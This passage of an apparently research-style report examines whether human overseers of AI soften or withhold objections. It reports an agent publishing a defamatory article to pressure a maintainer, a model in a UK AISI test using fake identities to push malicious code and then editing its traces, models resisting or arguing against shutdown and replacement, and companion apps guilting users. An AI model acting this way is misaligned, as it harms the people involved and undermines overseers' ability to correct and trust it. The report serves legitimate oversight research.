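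Shambaugh describes what happened next in *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (The Shamblog, 2026). The agent looked into his past contributions and searched the internet for personal information about him. It then published an article that presented invented details as fact and accused him of prejudice, insecurity, and rejecting the code because he felt threatened by AI. In a second post, the agent listed what it had learned, including that research into someone's history can be used as a weapon. Shambaugh concluded that the agent was trying to shame him into accepting its code.

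The person who ran the agent later came forward anonymously, in a statement reproduced in a follow-up Shamblog post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator said the project was a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, and denied having ordered the attack or read it before publication. They had supervised the agent with messages of five to ten words, often telling it to answer people itself and not to ask. The agent's personality file described it as a "scientific programming God" and told it not to back down when it was right, but did not tell it to be malicious. When the agent reported that people were reacting badly to its article, the operator replied only that it should act more professionally. The agent kept running for six days after the article appeared.

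Nobody has confirmed the operator's account. Shambaugh put the probability at 75% that the agent had written and published the article without instruction or approval, 20% that the operator had directed or approved it, and 5% that a human had written it and there was no agent. The agent had been active for 59 hours without a break and had later posted an apology, which didn't fit a human troll. But the operator was anonymous, and Shambaugh had no record of what the agent did outside GitHub, the site where the exchange took place.

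Shambaugh's posts show no sign that he gave way. He wrote that he could handle a blog post, but that terror was the appropriate response to what it meant. He worried, for instance, that an AI system screening him for a future job might find the article and report that he was prejudiced. He then publicised the dispute, asked the operator to shut the agent down, and asked GitHub to keep the agent's account as a public record. The agent soon became inactive on GitHub.

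According to the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, he gave up a great deal of privacy by speaking out, and some of the resulting press coverage attributed AI-invented quotations to him.

His refusal is weak evidence about overseers in general, because he was unusually well placed to refuse. He needed nothing from the agent, a written policy supported his decision, and he had fellow maintainers. Other maintainers who read about the case might decide that rejecting an agent's code isn't worth a fight, just as some of the MBA students in the previous section had learned from what happened to colleagues to keep quiet. If a maintainer accepted a doubtful change for this reason, the public record would show an ordinary approval.

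The operator was closer to being the agent's overseer than Shambaugh, who could reject its code but had no way to stop it. The operator's one known objection was very mild, but fear doesn't seem to be the reason. Shambaugh suspected that the operator was too interested in the experiment to end it.

### Fake accounts in a British government test

In July 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests what advanced AI models can do, set seven models a hacking exercise on simulated networks, with 122 runs in total. The models had open internet access, and AISI had switched off the filters that developers use to block dangerous cyber activity. AISI's *Incident Report* counts 19 unauthorised actions, across 10 runs, in which agents targeted real people and organisations. Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 took 17 of these actions and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two. Anthropic's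 own analysis, *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), published in October, reports such actions in nine of Mythos 5's 43 runs.

In the most serious case, Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real open-source project and created several fake identities to press the maintainer to approve it. It told the maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair" (Constantin, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*, 2026). After someone publicly challenged the code, the model edited its earlier activity to make it look harmless and considered continuing under a new identity. The maintainer rejected the code, and AISI found no evidence of real-world harm. Anthropic called the behaviour "a severe form of dishonesty" (Bot Mutiny, *Claude Mythos 5 Fake Identities in UK AISI Test*, 2026). AISI warned that in several cases the margin between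 failure and success was narrow and depended on human vigilance.

This incident shows that a model can pressure a person who stands in its way even if nobody told it to. But it is little evidence about fear of AI, because the pressure came through fake identities. If the maintainer took them for real people, it was the ordinary pressure that comes from several impatient strangers who seem to agree.

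The AISI staff who ran the exercise were overseeing a frontier system. They stopped every run within an hour of the first alert and published an account a week later, including criticism of their own test design. The report shows that the institute was willing to publicise a serious fault in a powerful model, though it can't show whether any individual held something back.

AISI researchers Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) later replayed the episode in simulation to find out why the model had behaved as it did, and reported the results in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*. They edited the summary of earlier work from which the model resumed its task, adding up to 16 pieces of information suggesting or stating that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the exercise. Even with all 16 in place, Mythos 5 attacked in every sample. When they also added a section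 plainly telling it not to attack, it attacked in 3 of 25 samples.

An overseer who is nervous about objecting may soften the objection by mentioning a worrying fact and hoping that the system draws the right conclusion, much as the first officers in the previous section hinted at a storm. In this simulation, the facts alone did not stop the model, but a direct prohibition usually did. The prohibition was in the model's own summary, not an order from a person, so an overseer's order might work better or worse. The three remaining attacks could also discourage overseers by convincing them that objecting is useless rather than dangerous.

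### From the 2025 blackmail tests to newer models

Earlier evidence of AI systems threatening people came from invented scenarios. In tests that Anthropic published in 2025, models tried to avoid shutdown by threatening to reveal extramarital affairs, leaking confidential information and taking lethal actions. As The Shamblog notes, Anthropic called these scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely. The models threatened fictional people, so the tests could not show how a real overseer would respond.

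Newer models vary widely. Järviniemi and colleagues put eight models through 100 simulated cybersecurity scenarios and measured how often each tried to deliver malicious code to someone outside the exercise:

| Developer | Model | Share of samples with an attempted delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Opus 4.8 | 8% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5 | 60% |
| Anthropic | Opus 5 | 1% |
| Anthropic | Mythos 5.1 | 0.3% |
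| Anthropic | Opus 5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.5 | 0% |
| OpenAI | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7% |
| OpenAI | GPT-6 Astra | 32% |

Anthropic's models improved sharply after Mythos 5, while the rate rose with each newer OpenAI model. Both trends are hard to interpret. The newer Anthropic models were much more likely to suspect that their conduct was being tested, which Mythos 5 considered in only 2% of samples, so they may have behaved better because they thought someone was checking. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that Anthropic and AISI disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the change. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of samples that the results it was seeing were fabricated, so it might act differently where it believed the consequences were real.

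The table also measures attempts to deliver malicious code, which isn't the same as intimidating a reviewer. It can't show whether an overseer is more likely to face a threat today than in 2025. But it gives overseers some grounds for the third premise, because some recent models have acted against outsiders while pursuing a task, and AISI can't yet say why the better-behaved models stopped.

### Whether threats lead to silence

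Both maintainers who came under pressure refused to give way. This would count against the argument from fear if their cases were typical, but there is good reason to think they aren't. Shambaugh chose to publicise the agent's article, and AISI found the fake accounts after a security alert. A maintainer who felt intimidated and approved the code would have had less reason to tell anyone, and perhaps some reason to keep quiet.

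Experiments avoid this problem because researchers choose the participants before anyone knows how they will respond. Two studies come close to addressing the question, although their participants took orders from a machine rather than overseeing one.

In Stanley Milgram's obedience experiments of the 1960s, an experimenter told participants to give another person what they believed were increasingly painful electric shocks. Grzyb, Maj and Dolinski (2023), in *Obedience to Robot*, repeated a version of this procedure with a humanoid robot giving the orders to some participants and a human giving them to others. About 90% of each group obeyed to the end.

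People will evidently obey a robot's order to do something they would normally find wrong. But the robot had no obvious way to punish participants, so they probably didn't obey out of fear of it. They probably treated the robot as speaking for the scientists who ran the study. They may also have assumed that a university wouldn't allow anyone to come to harm. The study had only 40 participants, too few to reveal a moderate difference between obedience to the robot and obedience to the human.

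Lanz, Briker and Gerpott (2024) reached a different result in *Employees Adhere More to Unethical Instructions from Human Than AI Supervisors*. In four experiments with 1,701 participants in total, people were less willing to follow an unethical instruction from an AI supervisor than from a human one. The difference held in an experiment that used incentives, so it is less likely to reflect only how people like to describe themselves.

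These experiments suggest that people submit less readily to an AI than to a human boss. They are better evidence on this than the robot study because they were much larger and their setting was closer to the workplaces where oversight happens.

Supporters of the argument from fear can reply that these results may not apply to more powerful AI systems. Lanz and colleagues found that people obeyed an AI supervisor less than a human one, partly because they saw less of a mind in it. As AI systems remember more and argue back more fluently, people may come to see more of a mind in them, and the gap could shrink. An AI supervisor in an experiment also has no lasting power over the participants, so the results leave open how people would treat an AI that could affect their careers, which is the situation the argument is about.

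Refusing an order also differs from raising an objection, because a participant who refuses has received a clear instruction and knows what obeying would mean, whereas an overseer often has to speak up uninvited about a fault that only she has noticed. A direct test of whether threat leads to silence would vary how much an AI could harm its overseers, then compare the faults they privately noticed with the faults they reported.

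### Surveys about a robot uprising

Some people say they are polite to AI in case it one day turns on humanity. In December 2024 the publisher Future surveyed 510 people in the US and 518 in the UK. Tom's Guide's *New survey reveals how polite we are to AI assistants* reports that 12% of respondents gave a robot uprising as a reason for their politeness, down from 18% in the previous poll.

The fall may not be real. TechRadar's *Are you polite to ChatGPT?*, which covers the same survey, reports that 18% of polite American AI users mentioned an uprising. Since 67% of American AI users said they were polite, that is 12% of all American AI users. The British figures, 17% of the 71% who were polite, also come to 12%. So the two percentages could easily describe the same answers, one as a share of polite users and the other as a share of all users. Only about half of the people surveyed used AI,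 so the figure would be about 6% of everyone Future asked.

The polite users also seem to have had only two reasons to choose from, because the shares who said that manners were simply nice and who mentioned an uprising add up to 100% in both countries. People could have picked the uprising answer for fun, and Tom's Guide calls those answers playful. A joke requires no sacrifice, so it doesn't show that the person would give up anything to avoid an AI's anger. The person may still be worried, though, since people also joke about things that frighten them.

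In a June 2024 Talker Research survey of 2,000 Americans, 39% thought our past behaviour towards AI would one day count in some way. The respondents had volunteered for online surveys in return for small rewards, so they may not represent Americans in general. The statement also didn't specify who would take the behaviour into account or whether anyone would suffer for it, so someone could agree because she expects companies to keep records of how customers talk to chatbots.

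Both surveys predate the attack on Shambaugh and the AISI incident, so fear may have grown since. But they measured manners, and a user who says "please" to an AI can still reject all its answers. Fear is also a poor explanation for the manners. When Talker Research asked polite users for their reasons, 68% said it was just their way, and 29% said that everyone deserves good manners, whether human or not.

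## The view that courtesy and sympathy soften judgement of machines

Most of the polite users in the Talker Research survey said they were polite simply out of habit. An overseer with the same habit might rate a poor answer generously, or hesitate to stop a system whose output includes a request to keep running, without fearing the system.

Researchers have tested whether people soften what they say about a machine, and whether they hesitate to act against one. Their participants were mostly students in laboratories, and none had the job of supervising an advanced AI system.

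### Computers as social actors

Clifford Nass, a communication researcher at Stanford University, developed the idea with several colleagues in the 1990s. The survey researcher Tourangeau (2001) summarised their thesis as the claim that people treat computers as social actors, not as inanimate tools. Nass and Moon (2000), in *Machines and Mindlessness*, argued that people do this "mindlessly", applying social rules before asking whether the rules make sense. A person can therefore be polite to a computer without believing that it has feelings.

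*The CASA theory no longer applies to desktop computers* (Heyselaar, 2023) recounts the evolutionary explanation behind the theory that "computers are social actors" (CASA). For most of human history, only living creatures, mainly other people, showed rich social behaviour. Human brains evolved quick, automatic responses to it, and a computer that praises someone or asks them a question sets off the same responses. If this is right, those responses shouldn't change much with experience of computers or after a few decades of living with them.

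Nass later listed features that he expected to make people polite to a computer, including language, a voice, signs of emotion, attention to the user, unpredictability, and a role that people traditionally fill, such as teaching. Current chatbots have most of these, so his theory predicts that people will be more polite to them than to the computers he tested.

### The 1999 politeness experiment

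Reeves and Nass (1996) illustrated the rule they had in mind with a telephone call. If an author rings you and asks how you liked his book, you will probably say it was fine. You might be less kind if somebody else rang and asked the same question. Nass, Moon and Carney (1999), in *Are People Polite to Computers?*, tested whether people also spare a computer that asks about itself. Each participant went through four stages:

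1. A computer taught the participant 20 facts about American culture, such as the share of teenagers who kiss on a first date. It supposedly chose facts to suit what she already knew, but everyone saw the same ones.
2. The computer gave her a multiple-choice test with 12 questions.
3. It told her that she had got eight answers right, and praised its own teaching. Everyone received the same score.
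4. She rated the computer's performance by saying how well 21 descriptions, such as "helpful" and "competent", fitted it.

Only the last stage differed between participants. Ten gave their ratings on the computer that had taught them, ten on an identical computer elsewhere, and ten on paper. The researchers had removed anything that might make the machine seem human, so it had no face or voice, and its text used "this computer" instead of "I".

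The participants who answered on the computer that had taught them rated it higher than either of the other groups did. Heyselaar gives the averages as 5.6 out of 10 on the same computer and 4.5 on a separate, identical one. Ratings on the same computer also varied less. The researchers took this as another sign of white lies, since polite answers tend to be alike. A second experiment, with a computer that spoke, produced the same pattern. The participants had long experience with computers and denied having been polite to one.

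This looks like softening, but the researchers inferred it from differences between groups and did not record what any participant privately thought of the computer.

### What ten people per group can show

Psychologists often express the size of an effect as Cohen's *d*, the difference between two groups' averages divided by the standard deviation, which measures how much individuals within a group vary. By convention, 0.2 is small and 0.8 is large. The differences that Nass and his colleagues found ranged from 1.07 to 2.06, much larger than social psychologists usually see.

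Using groups of only ten people could explain much of this. Two or three generous participants can shift the average of such a small group considerably. A difference between two groups of ten has to reach a *d* of about 0.94 before the usual test counts it as statistically significant. If politeness really raises ratings by a *d* of 0.3, an experiment of this size would detect the effect only about one time in ten, and its estimate would then be at least three times too large. Statisticians call this exaggeration the winner's curse, and it shapes what people read because journals are more likely to publish experiments that detect an effect.

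The estimates are also very imprecise. For a *d* of 1.07 and groups of ten, the 95% confidence interval runs from roughly 0.1 to 2.0, so the true effect could be anywhere from barely noticeable to very large.

None of this proves that the original result was a fluke, and the two experiments agreed. But both came from the same laboratory, so the theory needed larger tests by other researchers.

### Larger tests by other researchers

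Tourangeau, Mick Couper and Darby Steiger criticised the 1999 experiment for its small student sample and laboratory setting. They ran two web surveys and a telephone survey, each with more than 1,000 people. They made the interface more human in some versions by adding cues such as pictures or a voice, and tested whether people presented themselves more favourably to those versions. They found one significant effect across the three surveys, and it was very small. The surveys measured how people described themselves, so they are only indirect evidence about how people judge a machine.

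Hoffmann and colleagues stayed closer to the original design, having 63 people interact with MAX, a life-sized virtual man, and then rate him. People rated his competence higher when he asked for the ratings himself than when they filled in a questionnaire in the same room (*d* = 0.66). Ratings of his friendliness, naturalness and activity showed no such difference. The theory predicts kinder ratings on all four scales, and one positive result among several comparisons could easily be chance.

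Carolus and colleagues had 108 participants rate a smartphone. The ratings were about the same whether participants answered on that phone or on another one like it, but harsher when they answered on their own phone, perhaps because they felt freer to be honest there.

If human-like features trigger politeness, a humanoid robot should draw more of it than any of these devices. Leichtmann and Nitsch tested this in a 2020 study of 107 students at a German military university. Each student talked for about a minute and a half with Pepper, a humanoid robot, about the laboratory's bare walls. Pepper, a different robot or a tablet then asked the student to rate Pepper aloud. On a five-point scale, Pepper's likeability averaged 3.05 when Pepper asked, 2.78 when the other robot asked and 3.09 when the tablet asked. None of the differences was significant, and the data did not support the researchers'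 hypotheses.

Leichtmann and Nitsch pointed out that their experiment was too small to have a good chance of detecting an effect of the size typical in social psychology, which would have required about 222 participants. The conversation was also so short and pleasant that the students may have had nothing unkind to hold back, whereas an overseer has to comment on faults.

Heyselaar repeated the 1999 experiment as closely as possible, using the original scripts and 132 participants at a Dutch university, but left out the paper questionnaire. The average rating was 5.7 whether participants gave it on the same computer or the other one. The ratings didn't vary less on the same computer either. With a sample of this size, the result rules out an effect close to the size of the original, but a *d* of up to about 0.3 remains possible.

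Heyselaar concludes that the effect was real in the 1990s but has since disappeared for desktop computers. Few people then had used a computer that taught, praised or asked questions, and people may treat a machine socially only while it is new to them. The experiment can't confirm this explanation, because an effect that was always small or absent would have produced the same result in 2022. That simpler explanation is at least as likely, since groups of ten give unreliable estimates. Heyselaar also suggests that participants may have been polite to both computers, in which case the theory could still hold. People now expect computers to share data over the internet, so participants may have assumed that the first computer would receive their ratings wherever they gave them.

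### What the theory predicts for chatbots

Nass's list of features implies that people should be more polite to a chatbot than to a 1990s computer. If Heyselaar is right about novelty, they should become less polite as they get used to chatbots. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still calls the theory a useful anchor for thinking about politeness to language models, but nobody seems to have published a repeat of the 1999 experiment with a current chatbot. Researchers could run one fairly cheaply by having a chatbot do a mediocre job, asking half the participants to rate it in the chat and the other half on a separate form, and comparing the ratings.

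Indirect evidence suggests that people hold back less with machines than with other people. Aharoni and Fridlund (2006) found that participants tried harder to defer to, engage or appease an interviewer they believed to be human than a computer interviewer. In six studies with 3,341 participants in total, Raveendhran and Foulk (2026) found that people feared negative judgement less after receiving support from an AI than from a human. In *Observe, Ask, Intervene* (2025), which tested a virtual co-host for online meetings, one participant expected to answer the co-host more honestly because it was "an inanimate being".

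This evidence is about the difference between humans and machines, so an overseer could be franker with a chatbot than with a colleague and still soften her criticism a little. She could also be deliberately courteous, unlike Nass's participants, who denied being polite to a computer. Two-thirds of the American AI users in Future's 2024 survey said they were polite to AI. Someone who knows she is being courteous can presumably say "please" and still give a low score.

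### A robot that asks to stay on

Rating a machine does it no visible harm. Switching it off is more drastic, and people might be reluctant to do that even if they rate it honestly. *Do a robot's social skills and its objection discourage interactants* (Horstmann, Bock and colleagues, 2018) tested this with 85 people, nearly all of them students.

Each participant spent about ten minutes alone with Nao, a small humanoid robot, planning a week's activities and answering questions such as whether they preferred pizza or pasta. A hidden experimenter controlled the robot. With some participants it joked and talked about itself, while with others it kept to the task. Afterwards a voice from a loudspeaker said the data needed time to save and the participant could switch the robot off if they liked. With about half of the participants, the robot then begged not to be switched off and said it was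 scared of the dark.

Thirteen of the 43 participants who heard the plea left the robot on (30%), compared with one of the 42 who heard no plea (2%). Whether the robot had been sociable beforehand made no significant difference to the decision.

Participants who did switch the robot off took longer over it if it had pleaded, 10.0 seconds on average against 4.7. The longest delays came from people whose robot had been businesslike until then:

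| Robot's earlier manner | Average delay after a plea | Average delay without a plea |
|---|---|---|
| Sociable | 6.2 seconds | 5.1 seconds |
| Businesslike | 14.4 seconds | 4.3 seconds |

Sympathy doesn't explain this pattern well. People liked the sociable robot more and found it more stressful to switch off, but they didn't hesitate longer. Horstmann and colleagues suggest that the plea puzzled people who had taken the robot for a mere machine, and they needed time to make sense of it. Delays after the businesslike robot's plea also varied greatly, so a few very slow participants may have raised the average.

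The reasons people gave for leaving the robot on are consistent with sympathy. Fourteen people did so, and some gave more than one reason. Eight felt sorry for it, six didn't want to act against its will, three said they had been free to choose, two were curious whether it would keep interacting, two were afraid of doing something wrong, and one was surprised. Nobody mentioned fearing what the robot might do to them, so leaving it on wasn't appeasement.

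The experiment shows that a plea can change what people do, but participants lost nothing by giving in. They had no reason to want the robot off, and had only been told over a loudspeaker that they could switch it off. An overseer who stops a system normally thinks it is causing harm that will continue if she lets it run. Even without such a reason, 70% of those who heard the plea switched the robot off.

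Horstmann and colleagues report that, in an earlier experiment by Christoph Bartneck and colleagues, participants took about three times as long to switch off a robot that had made agreeable and intelligent suggestions in a game they had played together. The delay didn't depend on the robot pleading. But the participants were following an instruction to switch it off, and a delay of some seconds would rarely matter in oversight.

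Other experiments by Bartneck suggest that instructions usually overcome people's reluctance. He and his colleagues repeated one of Milgram's obedience experiments with a robot as the victim. Participants felt uncomfortable and showed compassion for the robot, but all of them gave it the maximum shock, compared with 40% in Milgram's version with a human victim. In another experiment, every participant obeyed an order to destroy a small robot with a hammer. That robot looked more like a toy insect than a person, so it may not have aroused much sympathy.

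An overseer whose instructions tell her exactly when to shut a system down is in a similar position to these participants. One who has to decide for herself is more like the people alone with Nao, and a plea is more likely to sway her.

### Companion apps that resist a goodbye

Companion apps offer conversation with an AI friend or partner, and many of their makers earn more when people stay longer. *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp, 2025) examines what these apps do when a user tries to leave.

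The researchers first checked whether users say goodbye at all. A person can close an app without a word, so a farewell is a small courtesy to a machine. Users said goodbye in 23% of conversations with Cleverbot, an older chatbot, and in about 12% of those with both a wellness app and an AI companion in an earlier study. The share rose with the length of the conversation, and exceeded half in some of the longest.

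The researchers then had a language model play the user on six popular apps. In each of 1,200 conversations, it chatted briefly, said goodbye, and recorded the reply. In 37% of cases the app responded with an emotional tactic, such as making the user feel guilty for leaving so soon or hinting at something they would miss. One example was "I exist solely for you. Please don't leave".

De Freitas and colleagues tested whether such replies work in experiments with 3,300 American adults in simulated chats. The tactics raised engagement after the goodbye by up to 14 times. People who meant to leave had little reason to write more, so even a large increase may mean only a short exchange.

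The researchers found that these people stayed out of curiosity or anger rather than guilt or kindness. Some wanted to hear what the app had to tell them, and others stayed to object to being held back. The same tactics made people more likely to see the app as manipulative and to say they would stop using it, and needy or coercive messages had the strongest effect. An emotional appeal can therefore hold someone's attention without winning them over, and an overseer who recognises it as a tactic may become stricter.

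The participants were consumers leaving a chat, and nobody had asked them to judge the app's work. The experiments show that current AI systems can delay an action people have already decided on, but not that the systems can make people abandon it.

### How models argue against their own shutdown

The pleading robot followed a script, but language models sometimes argue for staying in service without being scripted to, although models differ widely. Anthropic's *Commitments on model deprecation and preservation* (2025) reports that in fictional tests, Claude Opus 4 argued for its continued existence when it faced replacement, particularly by a model that didn't share its values. When Anthropic interviewed an older model, Claude Sonnet 3.6, before retiring it, the model was generally neutral about its retirement but asked the company to standardise such interviews and to support users attached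 to particular models.

An AI system's arguments for keeping itself in service need not sound like pleas. In *Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026), Migliarini, Pereira Pizzini and colleagues asked 23 models to decide whether a company should replace one AI system with another that scored slightly better on average. Each model made every decision twice with identical scores, once as the system in service and once as its proposed replacement. A consistent adviser would recommend the same system both times. The researchers counted how often a model recommended itself in both roles.

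Most of the models did this in more than 40% of 1,000 scenarios. The rate was 3.5% for Claude Sonnet 4.5, 61.3% for GPT-5.2 and 77.7% for a version of Grok 4. The models often cited "switching costs", "operational risks" or "proven reliability" when playing the old system, though the scenario had mentioned none of these, and dismissed the same concerns when playing the replacement. The bias was strongest when the new system was less than two percentage points better, and models that reasoned for longer were generally less biased.

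These results may overstate any drive for self-preservation, because a model that argues for whatever role the prompt assigns would also score highly. Developers have released many newer models since then. But an overseer deciding about a replacement receives the same one-sided advice whatever the cause.

Researchers have also trained models to resist shutdown in order to study the behaviour. *Shared SFT Lessons Across Alignment, Model Organisms, and Toy Models* (de la Fuente and Conmy, 2026) describes one such model playing a university help-desk assistant while the university moved its accounts to a new system. The user repeatedly asked for a short incident note and said she didn't want a pitch. The model didn't refuse the request or lie, but it still recommended keeping itself available throughout the move, citing the troubleshooting context it had built up and the risks of a transition.

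Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, use a grading scale that treats such arguments as mostly misaligned, including proposals to run the old and new systems in parallel or to revisit the question next quarter. A developer could also produce this behaviour by accident. Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues (2026), in *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects*, searched for ordinary-looking training data that changes a model's behaviour in unexpected ways. One behaviour they induced was resisting shutdown, which they define to include pleading, delaying, using guilt and enlisting the user's help. When machine-learning researchers read a sample of datasets covering several behaviours, they picked the right side effect 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

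A practical argument against shutdown may work better on an overseer than a plea of fear. She can recognise an appeal to her feelings and discount it, but if an agent warns that a shutdown would lose a week of context, the warning may be true, and she can agree without feeling that she has given in. She could use the method of Migliarini and colleagues and ask another model, with no stake in the decision, whether the same loss would justify keeping the system. Experiments have so far tested emotional pleas, so it is not known how often people give in to practical arguments.

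### Kind ratings and reluctant shutdowns

There is stronger evidence that people are reluctant to act against a machine that objects than that they soften their ratings of machines. Horstmann and colleagues found a large difference between groups that differed only in whether the robot pleaded, and many of the people who left it on said they did so out of pity or respect for its wishes. But this was one experiment with 85 people and a harmless robot, and it needs repeating with a task in which leaving the machine on does some damage. The first evidence for softened ratings came from far fewer people and gave a much larger estimated effect, which mostly vanished when other researchers tested for it with bigger samples.

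Even a small effect on ratings could matter in training, depending on how developers collect them. Raters who score one answer at a time can be slightly generous to every answer. If they instead have to pick the better of two answers, they can't favour both, so general politeness towards the machine would largely cancel out. Collecting scores on a separate form would also remove the situation that Nass thought made people polite, in which the questions about a machine's performance come from the machine itself.

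Reluctance to shut a system down is harder to correct by averaging, because it may affect only one person's decision on one occasion. In the database example, the agent might respond to the reviewer's refusal by saying that stopping halfway would waste the night's copying. She could let it finish out of sympathy for the project, if not for the agent. Her decision would then depend on whether she had settled beforehand what would make her stop it, since the people who listened when Nao begged had only been told that they could switch it off.

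## The view that people are blunt with AI and fail by trusting it too much

Sceptics think that an overseer who approves a bad plan usually had no doubts about it, whereas the arguments from fear and from courtesy both depend on her having had a doubt and held it back. People readily contradict AI systems, correct them and even swear at them, so an overseer who reports no fault probably never suspected one. Encouraging her to speak up would therefore achieve little.

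Most of the evidence that people are blunt with AI comes from ordinary chatbot users, and the evidence that they trust machines too much comes from experiments with students, pilots and doctors.

### How people talk to Claude

Shao, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale*, studied 249,834 conversations between users and Anthropic's chatbot Claude. The conversations were a random sample from two weeks in April and May 2026. To protect users' privacy, a language model labelled each conversation and the researchers saw only combined results. One label described the user's tone:

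| Tone | What the label means | Share of conversations |
|---|---|---|
| Blunt | Terse commands or bare requests, with no softening and no acknowledgement of the AI's output | 81.5% |
| Neutral | Matter-of-fact, without the usual polite phrases | 11.6% |
| Polite | "Please", "thank you", hedges or appreciation | 5.6% |
| Rude | Dismissive, condescending or hostile | 0.9% |
| Deferential | Excessively polite or apologetic, or hedging so much that users undercut their own authority | 0.4% |

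These figures seem to conflict with surveys in which two-thirds of American AI users called themselves polite. Part of the gap may come from how politeness was measured, since one "please" in a long conversation might not be enough to count as polite. But people may also be less courteous to AI than they think.

"Blunt" here describes only a manner of speaking. A user who types "summarise this report" is blunt, although she hasn't criticised anything. "Deferential" also describes a manner of speaking, but deference in this report means giving way while still holding a doubt. A user who doubts an answer but types "ok, use that" has deferred, though the model would probably label her blunt.

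### What users do with the answers

Shao and colleagues also recorded how users responded to Claude's output, which is closer to what an overseer does. The most common response was to adapt it by substantially reworking it for their own purposes. Critique, in which a user takes a critical stance and asks for specific changes, was most common in "operational" tasks such as an internal report, at 18%. Users rejected the output outright only 1% to 2% of the time, whatever the stakes.

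Users became more careful as the stakes rose, but only up to a point. The share who used an answer without changing it fell from 21% in the most trivial tasks to 13% in high-stakes ones, such as regulatory filings and contracts. The share who adapted the answer rose from 46% in trivial tasks to 60% in "consequential" ones, such as a delicate email to a client, then fell to 52% in high-stakes tasks. The share who critiqued it also fell at the highest stakes, to no more than about 13%, judging by the other percentages. The share who mainly asked for explanations rose from 11% to 21%.

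Shao and colleagues warn that this pattern could weaken human oversight where it matters most. The pattern fits the sceptics' view, because someone who doesn't understand a contract can ask what a clause means but may not see that it is wrong. However, users may also ask for an explanation as a sensible first step towards an objection, or as a polite way of making one, and the labels don't show why they asked.

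Users tend to speak up when something visibly goes wrong. About half of the conversations contained some friction, such as a misunderstanding or a wrong answer, and users actively tried to resolve it in 79% of those. Challenging Claude's reasoning led to a productive outcome about four times in five. Users therefore have a practical reason to contradict Claude, and little sign that doing so will harm them.

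The study has several limits as evidence about overseers:

- The users were consumers in a chat window. The sample excluded agents such as Claude Code, and so it excluded the approvals that reviewers give.
- A model assigned the labels. The researchers tested each label on ten public conversations, where the model at first matched their own judgement 56% of the time. They rewrote the instructions until it matched on all ten, but that doesn't show how well it did on the other conversations.
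- Nobody asked the users what they privately thought. An 18% rate of critique could mean that most answers were good, that users missed the faults, or that they noticed faults and let them pass.

### Softer words for people than for machines

Coelho et al. (2026) had native German speakers assemble an IKEA shelf with either a human partner or a robotic arm that supposedly understood speech. Participants used more direct commands with the robot, but also more stock polite requests such as "could you". With a human partner, they asked more questions and softened their words in subtler ways. They were still somewhat polite to the robot, but they seem to have put less thought into it.

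*Talking Past the Machine* (Mitiaeva and Xiao, 2026) cites *Should robots be polite?* (Lumer and Buschmeier, 2023) for a similar contrast, in which people save softened language for humans and take a more authoritative stance with AI. But Lumer and Buschmeier studied what people expect of polite robots, so their work is only indirect evidence about how people criticise robots. More broadly, *Indirect politeness of disconfirming answers to humans and robots* (Lumer, Lachenmaier and colleagues, 2023) reports that earlier findings on whether people are polite to robots contradict each other.

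Mitiaeva and Xiao compared 15,881 conversations with ChatGPT and 10,784 between people, measuring how closely each message resembled the previous one in vocabulary, style and sentiment. When a message contained hedges, apologies or other softening, replies between people tended to match it more closely, while users' replies to ChatGPT tended to match it less. So ChatGPT's politeness doesn't seem to make users write the same way. The comparison is imperfect because the human pairs were chatting about general topics, while many ChatGPT users wanted a task done.

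Any courtesy people show an AI may also wear off. *No Universal Courtesy* (2026) describes an experiment by Lazebnik and colleagues with 1,684 participants, whose politeness declined faster over a session with an AI than with another person. A human-like avatar slowed the decline. The paper also describes a study in which 25 people were more polite to ChatGPT when speaking than when typing. Some of the bluntness in written chats may therefore come from typing, and might not carry over to an AI agent with a face and a voice.

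Not all the evidence shows politeness fading. *Exploring Human-LLM Conversations* (2024) found that users thanked chatbots more often as a conversation went on, up to about the fourth turn. But they typically said thank you in their last message, so the increase may only reflect people thanking a chatbot when they have finished with it. Use of "please" rose at first and then fell.

### Swearing at chatbots

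In November 2026 the company Searchable published an analysis of how Americans insult chatbots. It used 8 million messages that people had voluntarily shared from their conversations with ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude, according to 24 Канал's *Величезна кількість людей ображає ШІ* (2026). NEWStalk 870's *Are you mean to your AI chatbot?* (2026) quotes the main result, that 33% of users had sworn at or insulted a chatbot in the past year.

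This is compatible with the 0.9% of conversations that Shao and colleagues' model labelled rude. If each conversation had a 0.9% chance of turning rude, about a third of people who had 44 conversations in a year would be rude at least once. A large minority of users can therefore lose their temper occasionally even though few conversations are rude.

Surveys that ask people about their own rudeness give much less consistent results. Only 7% of the 2,000 Americans in Talker Research's 2024 survey said they were sometimes impolite to AI. TechRadar's *I almost always say thanks to ChatGPT* reports a survey in which nearly 70% of users admitted swearing at chatbots out of frustration. *Customers Are Ditching Companies That Force Them to Talk to an AI* (Tangermann, 2026) reports a poll, commissioned by a maker of customer-service agents, in which 17% said they resorted to profanity to escape an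 automated agent. The questions and settings differed too much to combine the figures.

The reasons for swearing support the sceptics better than the totals do. 葉 (2026), in *近三分之一美國用戶罵 AI 機器人 Anthropic 新規遏止惡意行為*, reports that 52% of the abusive messages came after the chatbot had ignored an instruction, given a wrong or invented answer, or misunderstood the request. These users had noticed a fault and complained bluntly. But the data can't include faults that users missed, and they don't show how many users noticed a fault and gave up.

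An insult that doesn't identify the fault is also a poor objection. According to 24 Канал, users got the problem fixed after 31% of complaints that included swearing and 41% of calm corrections. Swearing may not have caused the difference, since people probably swear more after several attempts to fix a problem have failed.

### Working alongside an AI agent

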